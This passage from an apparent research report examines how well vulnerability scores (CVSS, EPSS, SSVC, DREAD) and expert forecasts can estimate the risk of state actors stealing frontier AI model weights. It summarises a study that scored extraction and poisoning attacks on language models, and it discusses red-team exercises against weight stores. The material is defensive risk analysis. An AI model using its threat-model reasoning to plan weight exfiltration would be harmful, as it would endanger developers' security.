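Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that experienced users had called difficult, so everyday disagreement is probably smaller, though it isn't negligible. They cite an earlier survey in which Holm and Afridi chose most of the flaws at random, and 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity class from the official score.

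Security training makes raters more accurate, but only to a limited extent. *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 35 computer science students without security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. After an introductory seminar, participants had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws by answering seven questions about each. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of the expert group behind CVSS. The professionals made fewer errors than the untrained students on all seven questions, and the security students did so on four. But the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. Raters who felt confident made significantly fewer errors on only two questions. The experiment left out the question about security domains because the CVSS experts couldn't agree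 on it themselves.

Averaging a team's ratings cancels out random differences but not a shared misunderstanding. Wunder and colleagues asked participants what the CVSS question about availability covers. According to the manual, it covers the performance and operation of the affected component, and 38% chose that answer. But 57% thought it also covered the data, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Nearly a third of the participants had never consulted the manual, although people who used the official documents while scoring did better. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force the low score that seemed right, so the score added nothing to that person's first impression.

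Adapting a score to a particular company makes scoring harder still. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* reports an experiment with 29 master's students, who found the guidelines significantly harder to apply to a segmented network than to an undivided one. A developer that isolates its weight store has a segmented network, the kind the students found harder.

RAND's experts, who disagreed most about state attackers, had to judge a whole class of operations against an imagined company. CVSS raters have an easier task, scoring a documented flaw from a short list of options, so there is little reason to expect RAND's experts to agree better than CVSS raters do. With little effort, a developer could test how consistent its own experts are by asking them to rate the same steps twice, some months apart, without showing them their earlier answers.

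### Scores for attacks on language models

Even raters who agree can't set priorities if every attack gets the same score. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested this on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types. They assessed the attacks with CVSS, OWASP's method, DREAD and SSVC. DREAD rates an attack from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. SSVC is a decision tree that ends in a recommended action instead of a number.

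Many of the questions barely distinguished the attacks from one another. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks were over a network. In SSVC, 53 had the same answer on whether a working demonstration existed. Within each type of attack, most of OWASP's factors varied by less than 10% of their average. Model extraction, which rebuilds an approximation of a model from its answers, is the type closest to weight theft. All eight extraction attacks harmed only confidentiality, so the questions about integrity and availability couldn't distinguish between them. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing systems are inadequate for these attacks and call for new ones.

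Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The raters were three language models, and the researchers averaged, rounded and then reviewed their scores. Averaging tends to narrow the spread of scores. In a trial on nine known flaws, the models reproduced the official CVSS answers for seven but the SSVC answers for only one. The official CVSS scores are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The attacks came largely from research papers, which helps explain why nearly all had a working demonstration.

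Total scores varied more than the separate answers suggest. The eight attacks that corrupt a model's training or the data it uses had CVSS scores from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical). But part of that spread comes from the question about security domains. One of the eight scores 7.5 (high) with the answer "yes" and would score 6.5 (medium) with "no". Differences in scores can therefore partly reflect how raters understood a confusing question, rather than differences between the attacks.

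### Severity and later exploitation

CVSS measures severity, but many organisations use it to decide which flaws to fix first, as if attackers preferred severe ones. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) tested the common rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more. Attackers exploited 276 of the 6,550 flaws in the test (4.2%) and 173 of the 2,773 flaws the rule selected (6.2%). The rule caught most of the exploited flaws because it selected so many, and a flaw it selected was only about one and a half times as likely to be exploited as one picked at random.

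EPSS, the alternative in that paper, is a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a published flaw. It uses data on past exploitation to identify which features of a flaw tend to come before an attack, such as the release of code that exploits it. A list of 1,091 flaws chosen with the first version of EPSS would have included as many of the exploited ones. FIRST, which also manages CVSS, now publishes daily EPSS scores that cover the next 30 days.

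Later versions of EPSS rank vulnerabilities much better than CVSS does. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared EPSS version 3 and CVSS against the exploitation that followed in December 2022. On a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1, EPSS scored 0.78 and CVSS 0.05. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports 0.633 for version 5 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for a random guess. The 2022 and 2026 figures aren't comparable because the exploitation data have changed.

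Empirical Security produces the scores that FIRST publishes, so it is assessing its own product. In an older comment published by CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a member of the EPSS interest group called the process opaque. Even as a member, the writer could see no more of the model's workings than any visitor to its website.

An independent test was less favourable. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, checked the EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. They used each flaw's score at the start of every month before it entered the catalogue. Only 19.9% of the flaws had reached 0.5 in any of those months, and 22.4% had no score.

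The missing scores are a limitation, since EPSS covers only published flaws and can't help predict an attack that uses a zero-day. The low scores are harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 flaws a 1% chance of being exploited, and attackers exploit 100 of them. Its probabilities were exactly right, even though every exploited flaw had a score of only 0.01. The model would seem to have failed if we looked only at the exploited flaws, so a test of its probabilities must also include the flaws that attackers didn't exploit.

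The same caution applies to the good result for CVSS in that study. Of 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months, 13 were known to have been exploited. Twelve of those 13 had CVSS scores of at least 7, but so did more than half of the 600. Only five flaws were in the top hundred of all four systems compared, which included SSVC and an index based on past exploits. Some disagreement is reasonable because severity and likelihood are different quantities, but it still means that a company's choice of scoring system can largely determine what it fixes first.

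### Why EPSS has no equivalent for weight theft

EPSS can improve because its makers can keep checking its probabilities against actual exploitation. Empirical Security's *introducing epss version 4* reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws a month. If the model gives 1,000 flaws a 10% chance each, about 100 should be exploited, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 80 to 120. A count of 50 or 200 would show that the probabilities were wrong. If four AI developers each had one theft forecast a year, it would take 250 years to collect 1,000 forecasts to check in the same way.

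Having more developers wouldn't solve the problem, because analysts can score a forecast only if they know what happened. Sensors on many networks record attempts to exploit published flaws, but analysts may never learn of a theft by a state.

Scores based on past attacks are also useful only if future attacks resemble them. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and found a high degree of disagreement. Three of the paper's six authors work for Lockheed Martin, which makes one of the systems, but their explanation of the EPSS results doesn't depend on that product. They explain that substation equipment gets very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it. A model trained mainly on common attacks will therefore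 underrate the risk from an attacker who wants to cut off a country's electricity. It will have the same problem with frontier weights if the thief is a state that wants the model for itself.

EPSS can still supply a small part of an estimate for weight theft. It can help a developer decide which published flaws to fix first, which makes it harder for an intruder to gain a foothold. It does not estimate the probability that the intruder will then reach the weight store or move the data out.

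### Experts and analysts who give probabilities

Without a statistical model, the developer depends on people's judgement. An expert is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, so measuring calibration requires more than one forecast. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of research on expert opinion, similarly defines frequency calibration as agreement between predictions and the observed frequency of the event.

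In *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), experts gave probabilities for 166 geopolitical events between September 2011 and May 2013. Half the experts answered at least 36 questions. The experts knew they would receive Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Brier scoring rewards people for stating what they believe, but it works only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

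In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. Their main error was too little confidence. An intelligence agency's probabilities can therefore be informative, though the study could include only forecasts whose outcomes became known.

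Structured methods seem to help, with some qualifications. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011, working in teams and short training in probability both improved accuracy. In a 2017 review of 33 expert elicitation studies, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. They held back some of the test questions to check the combined answers. Weighting by performance did better than equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a measure that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. The benefit came from the narrower ranges, since equal weighting was better calibrated on the held-back questions. A developer that mainly wants to avoid false confidence may therefore prefer equal weighting.

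None of these results shows that the same people would be well calibrated on weight theft. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a similar problem with predicting when AI will match human abilities. None of those forecasts can be checked yet, and people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. It is also unclear whether to trust subject experts or skilled forecasters, which for weight theft would mean choosing between security specialists and forecasters with a proven record.

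### Exercises against a stated attacker

Thefts of model weights are too rare and too well hidden to test experts' probability estimates, so a developer has to use other evidence. A red-team exercise, in which hired attackers try to reach the weights, produces results for single steps of an attack. Before the exercise, the experts should write down how likely each step is to succeed for a team with specified people, money, time and starting access.

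Suppose one expert gives such a team a 50% chance of getting from a foothold to the weight store, and another gives it 20%. If the team succeeds in 9 of 20 independent trials, that result is about 22 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. These figures are invented, as are those in the examples below. The developer can also check whether its staff noticed the team, which the success rate doesn't measure.

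The results apply to teams like the one in the exercise. A private team might have ten people and three months, a tiny fraction of what an OC5 operation has. Private testers must also obey the law and their contract, so they can't threaten employees' families or secretly alter a supplier's chips. If they fail, a state may still succeed by a route they weren't allowed to try.

A private team's failure is weak evidence that a developer's defences would stop an OC5 operation. Suppose the developer starts out thinking it equally likely that they would or wouldn't. The team has a 1% chance of success if they would, and only a 10% chance if they wouldn't, because it lacks a state's tools. If the team fails, the probability that the defences would stop an OC5 operation rises only from 50% to about 52%.

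| Result of the exercise | Probability that the defences would stop OC5 |
|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 50% |
| The private team fails | 52% |
| The private team succeeds | 9% |

The team's failure moves the estimate by only two points because the team was likely to fail either way. Its success would be alarming, because an operation with far greater resources could presumably do the same. Further failures by the same team would add even less than the first, since it would have the same skills and blind spots each time. A developer that reports a failed exercise as evidence of security against OC5 is therefore claiming much more than the exercise tested.

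### Forecasts of intermediate events

The experts can also forecast events that are more common than thefts and leave a public or internal record. For example, they could estimate the chance that a hired team will reach the weight store next quarter, that a supplier will disclose a break-in this year, or that prosecutors will charge someone with stealing an AI company's secrets. With 20 such questions a quarter at each of four developers, the experts would have 320 scored forecasts in a year, instead of four about theft.

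Such forecasts would expose an expert who is habitually overconfident, or who knows a lot about software but little about insiders. They would also test the values for some leaf steps, but they can't show how often the forecast events lead to a theft. An expert may be right about how many suppliers suffer break-ins and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how many of those break-ins lead to stolen weights. One large campaign against suppliers could also determine the answers to several questions, so 320 forecasts contain less information than 320 independent ones.

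### Shared incident reports

Developers could also pool their records of real intrusions. Suppose one developer has found eight intruders with a foothold, none of whom reached the weight store. At the usual 95% level, the chance that such an intruder reaches the store could still be as high as 31%. If five developers together had found 40 such intruders, three of whom reached the store, the estimate would be 7.5%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 20%. That range is still wide, but it is based on real attackers and would rule out an expert's estimate of 50%.

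The reports would have to include failed intrusions, because nobody could calculate a rate from successful ones alone, just as nobody can from a catalogue that lists only exploited flaws. The developers would also need common definitions of each step, since one company may count as a "foothold" what another records as a blocked email. Detailed reports could reveal a route missing from the attack tree, which neither repeated ratings nor a better average can do.

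Developers have reason to withhold this information, which could embarrass them or help the next attacker. They could send it to a trusted third party that publishes only the totals. But even fully honest reports would omit intruders nobody noticed, so the rate would be most reliable for the attackers that developers already detect.
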